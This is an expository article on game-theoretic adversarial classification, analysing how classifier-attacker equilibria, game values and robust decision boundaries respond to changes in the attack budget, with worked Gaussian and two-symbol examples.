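# How equilibria between classifiers and attackers respond to small changes in the attack

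## The game, the distributions an attack induces, and what "stable" can mean

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, as a spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. The textbook theory of classification assumes that the data come from a fixed source that does not depend on the rule. This assumption fails in spam filtering, fraud detection and computer security, where an attacker has a reason to alter the data. Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this situation, commonly as a game between the classifier and the attacker. The solution of the game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

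*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal statement of the game. It started from the arms race over spam, in which spammers padded their messages with innocent words and broke up telltale ones with stray punctuation, filter makers adjusted, and the spammers found new tricks. An equilibrium is a prediction of where such a race settles. But nobody knows an attacker's abilities exactly. If the real attack is slightly stronger than the assumed one, or just slightly different, the equilibrium computed in advance may be nearly right or badly wrong, depending partly on what "nearly right" means.

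### The players and the data

Each input is either benign (class 0) or malicious (class 1). The class priors π₀ and π₁ are the shares of inputs in each class, so they add up to one. The features follow class-conditional distributions, P₀ for benign inputs and P₁ for malicious inputs.

An attack is a map that takes each input x to an altered input a(x). If the attacker applies the map to every malicious input, the distribution of the malicious class changes from P₁ to Q₁, the induced class-conditional distribution. For any set S, Q₁(S) is the probability that the map sends an input drawn from P₁ into S. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) likewise describes the attacker as choosing a transformation that turns the density of the "bad" class into another density. An attacker may also randomise, sending the same input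 to different altered inputs with different probabilities.

In spam filtering the attacker controls only the malicious class, as both Dalvi and colleagues and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume in their models. In research on adversarial examples, which are images changed almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels them, the attacker can usually alter both classes, so benign data also have an induced distribution, Q₀. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) give each input x a neighbourhood of permitted replacements, usually everything within a distance ε of x, where ε is the attack budget.

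A classifier that answers yes or no amounts to a region A of the input space: it flags whatever falls inside A as malicious. Its error rate on the attacked data is

error(A) = π₀ Q₀(A) + π₁ Q₁(not A),

the share of false alarms plus the share of misses. The attack enters this formula only through Q₀ and Q₁. Two attackers who alter different individual messages but end up with the same overall mix cause the same error for every classifier. That is why it makes sense to measure a change in the attack by the change in the induced distributions, at least for questions about error.

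### Payoffs, strategies and the order of moves

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Here, the classifier's only objective is to minimize the error rate, and the attacker's is to maximize it. In a general-sum game, each side has its own payoff, and one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the classifier loses utility for measuring features and values different mistakes differently, while the attacker gains utility for each malicious input that gets through and loses utility for each feature changed. A spammer in that model will not rewrite an e-mail so much that it no longer sells the product.

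Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues illustrate the general-sum case with malware that sends spam from hijacked computers. A detector raises an alarm when the number of e-mails a machine sends exceeds a threshold. The attacker could evade it by sending almost none, but would then earn almost nothing. If the detector's owner lowered the threshold, the detector would flag too many innocent machines. The two may settle on a threshold and a sending rate that neither wants to change.

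*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) studies a middle case, in which the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus a cost for moving the data, and the classifier minimises the same quantity. The game therefore stays zero-sum despite the movement cost. A hard budget is the special case in which this cost is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it.

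A pure strategy is a single rule or attack, and a mixed strategy is a random draw among several. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender who weighs detections against false alarms and an attacker who weighs the profit from an attack against the penalty for being detected. It finds equilibria in which the defender draws the alarm threshold at random.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, pure or mixed, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. It suits players who move without seeing each other's choice. A Stackelberg equilibrium suits players who move in turn. The leader commits to a strategy, expecting the follower's best response, and the follower then responds. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues make the attacker the leader, since the owner of a spam filter can retune it after seeing the new spam. Work on robust classification generally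 makes the classifier the leader, with an attacker who studies the finished classifier.

The order can matter even in a zero-sum game. The classifier's error is never higher when the attacker commits first than when the classifier does, because whoever moves second has more information. If the two errors are equal, moving first is no disadvantage, and that shared error is the value of the game. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two orders for image classifiers. Its Stackelberg defender must commit to a single model, so the attacker never does worse there than in the Nash game, where the defender can conceal its choice of model by randomizing. In one version, on the standard image collection CIFAR-10, the attacker's payoffs were the same in both games, so disclosure did not hurt the defender.

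### Two kinds of distance between distributions

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all events S.

Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For distributions with densities, it equals half the area between the two curves. It does not depend on how far apart outcomes are.

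The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution, P, into another, Q. If P is a heap of sand to be rearranged into the shape of Q, a transport plan (or "coupling") lists how much sand moves from each place to each other place. W1 is the smallest average distance that the sand can travel under any plan. W∞ is the smallest that the longest distance traveled can be under any plan. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains informally that Q is within W∞ distance ε of P if moving each point of P by at most ε can produce Q.

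The attack budget can also be stated as a limit on distributions. For any fixed classifier, the worst error is the same whether the attacker moves individual points by at most ε or picks any pair of distributions within W∞ distance ε of the originals. Pydi and Jog (2021) prove this carefully in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, since earlier definitions of adversarial error differed in small ways and a few were not well defined.

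### The lowest error, and the attack that makes it highest

Suppose the attacker has fixed Q₀ and Q₁. The best classifier flags an input exactly when it is more likely to be malicious than benign, that is, when π₁q₁(x) exceeds π₀q₀(x), where q₀ and q₁ are the induced densities. With equal priors the error of any region A becomes

½ Q₀(A) + ½ (1 − Q₁(A)) = ½ − ½ (Q₁(A) − Q₀(A)).

To minimise it, choose the region where Q₁ exceeds Q₀ by as much as possible. That largest excess is the total variation distance, so

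lowest error = (1 − TV(Q₀, Q₁)) / 2.

The error is one half if the induced distributions coincide, because the classifier can only guess, and zero if they never overlap. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier has the lowest error.

An attacker who wants a high error should therefore push the two induced distributions together. Pydi and Jog prove that this is the whole story in the zero-sum game: the value under budget ε is the largest lowest-error that the attacker can bring about,

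value(ε) = the maximum of (1 − TV(Q₀, Q₁)) / 2 over all Q₀ within W∞ distance ε of P₀ and all Q₁ within W∞ distance ε of P₁.

Bhagoji and colleagues had reached the same number by a different argument, which shows why it is correct. If a benign input and a malicious input lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to a point between them, and no classifier can then get both right. We can match as much benign data as possible with malicious data at most 2ε away. Any classifier must make at least one mistake on each matched pair. The theorem is that the best classifier makes exactly one mistake per pair and no others.

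Suppose half the benign data sit at 0 and half at 10 on a line, half the malicious data sit at 1 and half at 20, and ε is 0.5. Without an attack, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. The attacker moves the data at 0 and at 1 to the midpoint, 0.5. Half of each class is now indistinguishable from half of the other, so the total variation distance is ½ and the value of the game is (1 − ½)/2 = ¼.

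In ordinary Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog also prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, so neither side needs to randomise and neither gains from moving second. The result covers two classes with any priors, provided that the classifier may use any decision region. They contrast it with an earlier proof that no equilibrium exists under a different notion of attack. Frank calls the classifier's equilibrium strategy an adversarial Bayes classifier; a shorter name is "robust classifier". The game's value is a lower bound on the worst-case error of neural networks and other restricted families, and so of every practical defence.

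### How far a small change can move the error

Now let the attack change, so that the induced distributions go from Q₀ and Q₁ to Q₀′ and Q₁′. Write δ₀ for the total variation distance between Q₀ and Q₀′, and δ₁ for the distance between Q₁ and Q₁′. Hold the classifier fixed at some region A. Its false alarm rate on benign data changes by at most δ₀, by the definition of total variation, and its miss rate on malicious data by at most δ₁. So its error changes by at most

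d = π₀δ₀ + π₁δ₁.

This holds for every classifier at once. Let A be optimal before the change, with error e, and let e′ be the lowest error after it. Classifier A has an error of at most e + d on the new data, so e′ is at most e + d. The same argument, starting from the new optimal classifier, shows that e is at most e′ + d. The lowest error therefore moves by at most d. A's error on the new data is at most e + d, which is at most e′ + 2d, so a defender who keeps A has an error at most 2d above the new lowest error.

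The same reasoning applies when the set of permitted attacks changes. Suppose every attack in either the old or the new set has a counterpart in the other whose induced distributions differ by at most d in the weighted sense above. Then each fixed classifier's worst-case error changes by at most d, the value of the game changes by at most d, and the old robust classifier stays within 2d of the new optimum. These bounds don't depend on Pydi and Jog's theorem or the existence of an equilibrium. They do require the zero-sum setting, or at least independent knowledge that the induced distributions moved only a little. In a general-sum game, a small change in the attacker's costs can make the attacker switch to a quite different attack, and d is then large.

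A toy example illustrates the bound. Every message is either "plain" or "suspicious", so there are only four deterministic classifiers. Benign and malicious messages are equally likely. A benign message is plain with probability 0.9, and a malicious one with probability 0.2. The attacker then rewrites one in eight of the suspicious malicious messages as plain, which changes the malicious distribution over (plain, suspicious) from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.7).

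| Classifier | Error before the attack | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flag suspicious messages | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Flag plain messages | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flag nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The total variation distance between the classes falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so the error, (1 − TV)/2, rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The benign data have not moved and the malicious data have moved by 0.1, so d = ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, and the error rises by exactly the 0.05 that the bound allows. If the attacker's limit goes up from one message in eight to one in four, the worst malicious distribution becomes (0.4, 0.6) and the error rises by another 0.05.

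Here the defender loses nothing by keeping the old classifier, because flagging suspicious messages is still the best rule. In other cases the loss can reach the full 2d allowed. If both classes start at (0.5, 0.5), every rule errs half the time, so flagging plain messages is as good as any other rule. If the malicious class then shifts to (0.4, 0.6), d is again 0.05, but flagging plain messages now has an error of 0.55, while flagging suspicious ones has an error of 0.45. The difference is 0.10, or 2d.

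The bound is weak because it measures changes in total variation, while attack budgets limit how far the data move. If all of a class sits at the point 0 and then moves to 0.01, both Wasserstein distances are 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1 because the two distributions never produce the same outcome. The bound is useless when d is that large. The same thing happens with any finite collection of photographs when every pixel is changed slightly, because the altered collection has no image in common with the original. The failure depends on how concentrated the data are. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by 0.1 gives a total variation distance of only about 0.04.

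So small shifts of the data need a different argument, and the form of the attacker's limit matters. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, replace the hard budget with a smoothly rising cost, such as the distance moved divided by ε, raised to a power greater than one. When a robust classifier fitted to a sample is used on the full distribution, its excess loss over the best possible classifier, including the attacker's costs, is at most a constant times the W1 distance between the sample and the full distribution. This bound has the same form as the 2d bound, with W1 in place of total variation, and the constant depends on the attacker's cost function.

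### Four senses of "stable"

The literature has no single agreed definition of a stable equilibrium, and writers use the word for at least four properties.

Value stability means that a small change in the attack changes the value of the game only a little. The bound above guarantees this when the change is small in total variation. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, study a closely related property, the sensitivity of a fixed classifier. They define it as the largest rate at which accuracy changes with any one parameter of the class-conditional distributions. They prove that, under mild conditions, the most accurate classifier is not the least sensitive, because a slight shift of its boundaries lowers its sensitivity, though usually its accuracy too. Sensitivity is also relevant to the value of the game. Small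 changes to the most accurate classifier's boundaries have no first-order effect on accuracy, so its sensitivity is also the rate at which the best attainable accuracy changes.

Strategy stability is a stronger condition, requiring that a small change in the attack move the equilibrium classifier only a little. To define it, we need a distance between classifiers, such as the share of inputs on which they disagree, and we need to ignore differences that have no effect. García Trillos and García Trillos note that under a hard budget the game does not penalize what a classifier does farther than ε from all the data, so robust classifiers can differ freely there. Ties in places that the data do reach are more troublesome. Frank treats two robust classifiers as equivalent if every region lying between them is also optimal, and reports that all robust classifiers are equivalent in this sense exactly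 when, under some optimal attack, the inputs that are equally likely to come from either class have probability zero. The example in which both classes were (0.5, 0.5) fails this test because every input is a tie.

For small attack budgets ε, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) bounds the distance between the robust classifier and the Bayes classifier in terms of ε. The result assumes that the densities are non-degenerate, which makes the Bayes classifier unique, and that the Bayes classifier's boundary is regular enough. If the boundary is smoother, the distance is at most proportional to ε.

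A third property is retraining stability. A classifier has it if it is already optimal on the attacked data it induces, so that retraining on those data returns the same classifier. This is usually called performative stability, a term from performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performatively stable models as the fixed points of retraining, and *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) concludes that they do not need to be retrained. If the attacker always gives a best response, such a classifier and that response form a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader instead chooses a classifier in anticipation of the attacker's reply. That classifier may not be optimal on the data the reply produces, in which case a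 defender who retrains on those data will replace it.

Prediction stability means that a single classifier's label for a single input does not change when the input moves slightly. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) defines it as no label change anywhere within distance ε of the input, and adds a weaker version that requires only a high probability of no change under random noise. A classifier can satisfy the weaker version on typical inputs but not the stronger one, because a small, deliberately chosen change can flip the label even when random noise rarely does.

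Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, turn prediction stability into a single number for the whole classifier, the probability that a random input lies within the budget of a point with the opposite label. Call it B. Let E be the classifier's ordinary excess error, meaning its error without an attack minus that of the Bayes classifier, and let E′ be its excess error under the worst attack, measured against the same benchmark. They prove that

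½ (E + B) ≤ E′ ≤ E + B.

The upper bound holds because an attack adds a mistake only on inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly and whose label the attacker can flip, and these have probability at most B. For the lower bound, the classifier is right at least half the time wherever it agrees with the Bayes classifier, so at least half of the vulnerable inputs there become new mistakes. Where it disagrees, the excess error E makes up the shortfall.

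Their inequality also gives a useful bound in some cases where total variation does not. The Bayes classifier has E = 0, so a budget of ε raises its error by at most B. The robust classifier does at least as well against the attack, so the value of the game also rises by at most B. If few inputs lie near the Bayes boundary, a small budget can raise the value only slightly, even when the attack moves the induced distributions by a total variation of 1.

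The two-symbol example has three of the four stability properties when the attacker can rewrite at most one in eight suspicious malicious messages. The game's value changes in proportion to the attacker's limit. The best rule stays the same until the attacker can raise the share of malicious messages that are plain to nine in ten, where the two classes have the same distribution. Retraining on the attacked data returns the same rule. The fourth property, prediction stability, fails for every input if a rewrite counts as a slight change, because one rewrite can flip the label the rule gives any message.

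### Why the value is steadier than the strategy

Berge's maximum theorem of 1959, a general result in optimisation, explains why value stability is easier to obtain than strategy stability. Suppose someone picks the best option from a set, and both the payoffs and the set depend on an outside parameter. If the payoff varies continuously with the option and the parameter, and the set is compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded) and changes continuously with the parameter, then the best attainable payoff varies continuously too. The theorem guarantees less about the best options themselves. If a sequence of best options converges as the parameter approaches a limit, it converges to a best option at that limit. But there may be other best options at the limit, far from any that were best just before it, and one of those may become the best choice once the parameter passes the limit.

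The classes that start at (0.5, 0.5) show how a small change in the attack can reverse the best strategy while barely changing the value. Suppose the benign class stays there and the malicious class moves to (0.5 − t, 0.5 + t). The lowest error is 0.5 − |t|/2, which is continuous in t. For any positive t, however small, the only best rule is to flag suspicious messages, and for any negative t it is to flag plain ones. At t = 0, every rule is optimal, including every random mixture.

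In a zero-sum game one applies the theorem twice, first to the attacker's choice against each fixed classifier and then to the classifier's choice. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. A classifier with a sharp boundary breaks continuity, because the error changes abruptly when an input crosses the boundary. Under a hard budget even the value can jump, as Kim and Kwon show with three classes. With smoother attack costs, they prove a result similar to Berge's. As the data distribution approaches a limit, the robust classifiers and the optimal attacks converge along some subsequence, and their limits are optimal for the limiting distribution. If the limiting distribution has only one robust classifier, every such subsequence converges to it, and the jump cannot happen.

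## Two Gaussian classes under a bounded shift

The simplest game with continuous data has one feature and two classes, each with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Benign inputs have mean −1 and malicious inputs have mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker sees each input and its class, and can move the input by at most ε in either direction. This game has an exact solution, which shows that value stability and strategy stability are different properties.

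### Why the best attack is a plain shift

Take a classifier that flags every input at or above a threshold c. The attacker can turn a benign input into a false alarm if it lies at c − ε or higher, and can hide a malicious input if it lies below c + ε. The worst-case error is therefore

π₀ P(benign input ≥ c − ε) + π₁ P(malicious input < c + ε).

Lowering the threshold by ε for benign inputs has the same effect as moving the benign class ε to the right, and raising it by ε for malicious inputs has the same effect as moving the malicious class ε to the left. So for ε below 1, the threshold's worst-case error equals its error without an attacker on two Gaussian classes with means −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε.

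A classifier that flags several separate intervals cannot do better than a threshold. Against any classifier, the attacker can shift every benign input right by ε and every malicious input left by ε. The two classes are then normal with means ±(1 − ε), and the classifier's error is at least that of the Bayes classifier for the shifted data. That Bayes classifier is a threshold, and no allowed attack can raise its error above its error on the shifted data. The shift and the threshold are therefore best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the version with several features in the same way, by finding a shift and a linear classifier that give matching bounds.

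With equal priors the threshold sits midway between the means, at 0, for every ε below 1. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ for its density. Then

value(ε) = Φ(−(1 − ε)),

which is 0.159 at ε = 0, 0.212 at ε = 0.2, 0.309 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, reach this formula by matching benign inputs with malicious ones exactly 2ε to their right. At ε = 0.5 they can match 62 per cent of each class, and the value is half of that.

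The derivative of the value is φ(1 − ε). It rises from 0.24 to 0.40 as ε approaches 1, so each equal increase in the budget raises the error slightly more than the last, but an increase of 0.01 never adds more than 0.004. The total variation bound is reasonably tight here. Shifting a standard normal distribution by 0.2 changes it by a total variation distance of 0.080, and the value rises by 0.053. About 9.7 per cent of inputs lie within 0.2 of the threshold, so the inequality of Zhang and colleagues puts the rise between 0.048 and 0.097. Those inputs are also the ones that lack prediction stability.

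Whether retraining changes the classifier depends on which of several equally damaging attacks the attacker picks. If the attacker shifts every input, 0 is still the best threshold on the resulting data, so retraining changes nothing. But the attacker can cause the same error before retraining by moving only the inputs whose labels can flip, and only just across the threshold. Malicious inputs then pile up just below 0 and benign ones just above it, and a defender who retrains on those data will reverse the labels within ε of the old threshold.

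### What happens when the budget reaches the midpoint

At ε = 1 the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution. Pydi and Jog show that from this point no classifier has a worst-case error below 0.5, and that the midpoint threshold does worse than 0.5 once ε exceeds 1. At ε = 1.5, for example, the threshold's worst-case error is 0.69, while a classifier that flags everything, or nothing, has an error of 0.5.

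Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, finds all the robust classifiers for this example with equal priors. Setting the derivative of the worst-case error to zero leaves only three candidates: the midpoint threshold, "flag everything" and "flag nothing". The threshold is optimal for ε ≤ 1 and the two constant rules are optimal for ε ≥ 1. So the robust classifier is unique, up to differences that do not affect the worst-case error, only when ε is less than 1, which is half the distance between the means. The minimum worst-case error is continuous at ε = 1, but the optimal classifier changes abruptly, since the two constant rules disagree on every input.

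Uniqueness also matters for training. Learning algorithms rarely minimise the error count directly, and instead minimise a smoother penalty, usually a convex one. Frank found in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) that, for data with densities, driving such a convex penalty to its minimum under attack is guaranteed to drive the worst-case error to its minimum if and only if the robust classifier is unique. In this example the guarantee holds when ε is below 1 and fails when ε is 1 or more.

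### Unequal priors

The threshold stayed at 0 because the two classes were equally common. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of inputs are benign and 20 per cent malicious. Write m for 1 − ε. On the shifted data the classifier should flag x when

0.2 exp(−(x − m)²/2) > 0.8 exp(−(x + m)²/2).

Taking logarithms and cancelling the squares leaves 2mx > ln 4, so the threshold is

c(ε) = ln 4 / (2(1 − ε)).

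The term 2(1 − ε)x is the evidence for malice from a reading of x, and ln 4 is the evidence against it from the priors. The attack shrinks the first term but not the second, so x must be larger to justify an alarm.

| Budget ε | Robust threshold | Value of the game | Worst-case error if the defender keeps the threshold 0.69 | Share of unaltered malicious inputs that the robust threshold catches |
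|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.186 | 0.208 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 6.93 | 0.200 | 0.316 | almost none |

The value is at most 0.2, because a classifier that flags nothing misses only the malicious fifth of the data, whatever the attacker does. The optimal threshold moves with ε, but this does not change the error to first order, so the value's slope in ε is π₀φ(c + m) + π₁φ(c − m). The two terms are equal at the optimum, and their sum is at most 0.16.

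The threshold has no such limit. It moves at a rate of ln 4 / (2(1 − ε)²), which is 0.69 at ε = 0, 2.8 at ε = 0.5 and 69 at ε = 0.9, and goes to infinity as ε approaches 1. The thresholds for ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.9 disagree on only about 8 per cent of unaltered inputs, because few inputs lie that far out, but these include nearly all the malicious inputs that the filter caught at ε = 0.5. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.014 to the value, but it reduces the share of unaltered malicious inputs that the filter catches from a third to fewer than two in a billion.

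Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, use the same numbers (a mean of 1, a malicious share of 0.2 and a budget of 0.5) to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and robustness. When nobody attacks, the robust threshold of 1.39 has an error of 0.137, compared with 0.112 for the Bayes threshold. Under attack, the Bayes threshold does worse than flagging nothing. They also prove that for any classifier, some linear classifier is at least as good both with and without the attack, so a larger neural network would not remove the conflict. With equal priors, the same threshold is best with and without the attack, so there is no conflict.

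Equal priors are a special case, and a small departure from them can change the robust classifier considerably. At ε = 0.9, changing the priors from 50:50 to 55:45 moves the robust threshold from 0 to 1.0. The value of the game falls from 0.460 to 0.442, but the robust classifier's error on unattacked data rises from 0.159 to 0.238. This rise is unexpected because imbalance normally makes classification easier, and here the Bayes error does fall slightly, to 0.157. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban give the exact condition for the effect in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021). In this game, it appears once ε exceeds 0.5.

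Imbalance does remove the tie at ε = 1. When the two shifted curves coincide, every input is four times as likely to be benign as malicious, so the only robust classifier is the one that flags nothing. The threshold moves toward that classifier as ε approaches 1.

### Several features and a limit on each

Most inputs have many features. Let the malicious class have mean μ = (μ₁, μ₂, …) and the benign class mean −μ, with equal priors. Within each class, the features are independent and have standard deviation 1. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε at once, as in attacks on images that alter every pixel slightly.

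A linear classifier adds up the features with weights wᵢ and flags the input if the total is positive. The attacker can push that total the wrong way by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. If all the means are positive (a negative one only flips a sign), the worst-case error is

Φ(−Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) / ‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. A feature with μᵢ below ε makes a negative contribution to the sum, so it should get no weight. For the others, the best weights are proportional to what is left of the mean. The solution is

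wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0), with value Φ(−‖w‖).

Bhagoji and colleagues derive the same result from the attacker's side. The best attack shifts each feature by the smaller of μᵢ and ε. This erases the class difference in any feature whose mean is at most ε in size, so those features help the classifier only when there is no attacker.

With means (1, 0.2) the solution is as follows.

| Budget ε | Weights | Value of the game | Robust classifier's error without an attack |
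|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.2) | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.183 | 0.155 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.212 | 0.159 |

The decision boundary turns by about 11 degrees in total and stops at ε = 0.2. From there up to ε = 1, the classifier uses only the first feature, so the game is the one-feature game again. Strategy stability holds in this case, since the weights change continuously and by no more than the budget does. The turn also loses little accuracy on unattacked data. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with equal priors and a small enough budget, the robust classifier's loss is at most proportional to ε².

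The value is more sensitive to the attack when there are many features. Take 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.03. Without an attack, the error is 0.001. The formula gives a value of Φ(−100(0.03 − ε)), which is 0.023 at ε = 0.01, 0.159 at ε = 0.02 and 0.5 at ε = 0.03. Shifting each feature by 0.03 standard deviations therefore reduces a nearly perfect classifier to chance. All the weights stay equal up to that point, so the best classifier does not change. Here the value is sensitive and the strategy is stable, which is the reverse of the case with unequal priors. The change in the induced distributions is large, however, because 10,000 shifts of 0.03 add up to a Euclidean distance of 3. The total variation distance between each class before and after the attack is 0.87.

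### When one classifier suits every budget

The boundary turned in the example with means (1, 0.2) because the attacker's limit did not match the shape of the data. The limit allowed the same change in each feature, which wipes out a weak feature before a strong one. If the attacker instead has a single Euclidean budget to spread over all the features, the best attack moves each class straight towards the other. This shortens μ without changing its direction, so the weights (1, 0.2) remain optimal up to a budget of 1.02, where the classes meet.

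Bhagoji and colleagues prove this for any covariance matrix Σ, provided the attacker's norm matches Σ, so that the attacker may move an input further in directions where the data vary more. The Bayes classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹μ, are then optimal at every budget. This is because rescaling the features so that the data vary equally in every direction also makes the attacker's limit the same in every direction. The result assumes equal priors. With unequal priors, the boundary keeps its direction, but its position shifts as it did with one feature.

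Without the match, the boundary generally rotates. Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues (2022), in *SynBench*, a method for testing pretrained models on synthetic Gaussian data, plot an example with two features and a Euclidean attacker. The robust classifiers for different budgets coincide if the data spread equally in all directions, but otherwise rotate steadily as ε increases. For the attacker with a separate limit on each feature, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find exactly when the robust and Bayes classifiers agree. If the features are independent, all the non-zero means must have the same size, and that size must be at least ε. The 10,000 equal features satisfy this, but Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unrealistic.

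The best attack on Gaussian classes with a common covariance still shifts each class uniformly, even when the boundary turns. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this again for equal priors and a budget too small to make the means meet. It also proves that only one linear classifier is optimal, up to rescaling of its weights.

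### An attacker who can reshape a class

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, Farokhi (2019) studies a related game. As before, the classifier is linear and the classes are Gaussian, but their covariances may differ. The attacker controls only the malicious class and replaces each input x with Ax + w, where A is a matrix and w is Gaussian noise. This lets the attacker stretch, squeeze or blur the class as well as shift it, and the result is still Gaussian. The limit applies to the average squared distance moved, so some inputs can move far if others barely move. The classifier maximises the share of malicious inputs it catches while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The attacker maximises the share missed, which is one minus the share caught, so their payoffs are directly opposed.

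The cap on false alarms changes how the classifier responds to a stronger attack. The attacker does not alter the benign data, so with a single feature the cap alone would determine the threshold, and a slightly stronger attack would not change it. With several features, the classifier can respond by changing its direction and then adjusting its threshold to match.

Farokhi computes each side's best response by convex optimisation and finds an equilibrium by letting the two sides adjust in turn. One test uses the health records of 70,000 people. The classifier tries to detect heart disease with a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent, and the attacker forges records to pass a life-insurance check. Without an attack, the classifier misses 20 per cent of the people with heart disease. It misses 98 per cent if only the attacker responds, and 63 per cent at the equilibrium.

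So anticipating the attack recovers less than half of what the attacker had gained. In the one-feature game with equal priors it recovers nothing, because the Bayes threshold is already the robust one. Farokhi computed the figures by fitting Gaussian curves to real records and restricting the attacker to linear changes plus noise. An attacker free to make any change could do at least as much damage to a given classifier.

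## How the best decision boundary moves as the attack budget grows

We could solve the Gaussian games exactly because the best attack was a plain shift. For most data the best attack is not that simple, but the robust classifier at ε = 0 is always the Bayes classifier, so we can start there and follow the decision boundary as the budget grows. We let the classifier use any decision region. The boundary usually moves smoothly at first, but at larger budgets it can jump, even where the value of the game is continuous.

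### The equation for a single threshold

Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of the benign and malicious classes, each multiplied by its prior, so that ρ = ρ₀ + ρ₁ is the density of all inputs. Suppose the classifier flags everything to the right of a threshold b. As in the Gaussian game, the attacker can cause false alarms with benign inputs above b − ε and misses with malicious inputs below b + ε. Moving b slightly to the right therefore removes false alarms at the rate ρ₀(b − ε) and adds misses at the rate ρ₁(b + ε). At the best threshold the two rates balance:

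ρ₀(b − ε) = ρ₁(b + ε).

At ε = 0 this is the usual condition for the Bayes boundary, where the two weighted densities are equal. García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *Adversarial Classification: Necessary Conditions and Geometric Flows*, derive the condition for any budget and then differentiate it. Since b depends on ε, the chain rule gives

ρ₀′ · (db/dε − 1) = ρ₁′ · (db/dε + 1),

and therefore

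db/dε = (ρ₀′ + ρ₁′) / (ρ₀′ − ρ₁′),

where ρ₀′ is the slope at b − ε and ρ₁′ the slope at b + ε.

The denominator is minus the second derivative of the worst-case error with respect to b, so it is negative at any ordinary minimum. At ε = 0 the numerator is the slope of ρ. The threshold therefore first moves in the direction that decreases ρ, towards sparser data, where fewer inputs are close enough for the attacker to flip.

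If one density rises at the threshold and the other falls, the numerator is no larger in magnitude than the denominator, so the threshold moves no faster than the budget. If both rise or both fall, the threshold moves faster than the budget. Both cases occur in the Gaussian game with an 80:20 split. At first, the benign density is falling at the threshold and the malicious density is rising, so the threshold moves at 0.69 times the rate of the budget. From ε ≈ 0.17, both densities are falling there, and the threshold moves faster than the budget.

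A decision region made of several intervals has one such equation for each endpoint, and each equation can be solved separately. García Trillos and Murray consider a case with equal priors in which the malicious class is a standard normal and the benign class is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier flags the interval from −2.57 to 1.24. With a budget of ε = 0.2, the endpoint equations give an interval from −3.10 to 1.39. The right endpoint moves by 0.16, less than the budget, because the densities slope in opposite directions there. The left endpoint, where both densities rise, moves by 0.53.

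### Two ways for the path to break off

The denominator is zero when the worst-case error, as a function of b, has a second derivative of zero at the threshold. A slight increase in the budget can then move the minimum a long way or remove it altogether. In the Gaussian game with equal priors, the denominator is proportional to 1 − ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 1, where every threshold has an error of one half. The value of the game avoids this problem because its rate of increase, ρ₀(b − ε) + ρ₁(b + ε), has no denominator.

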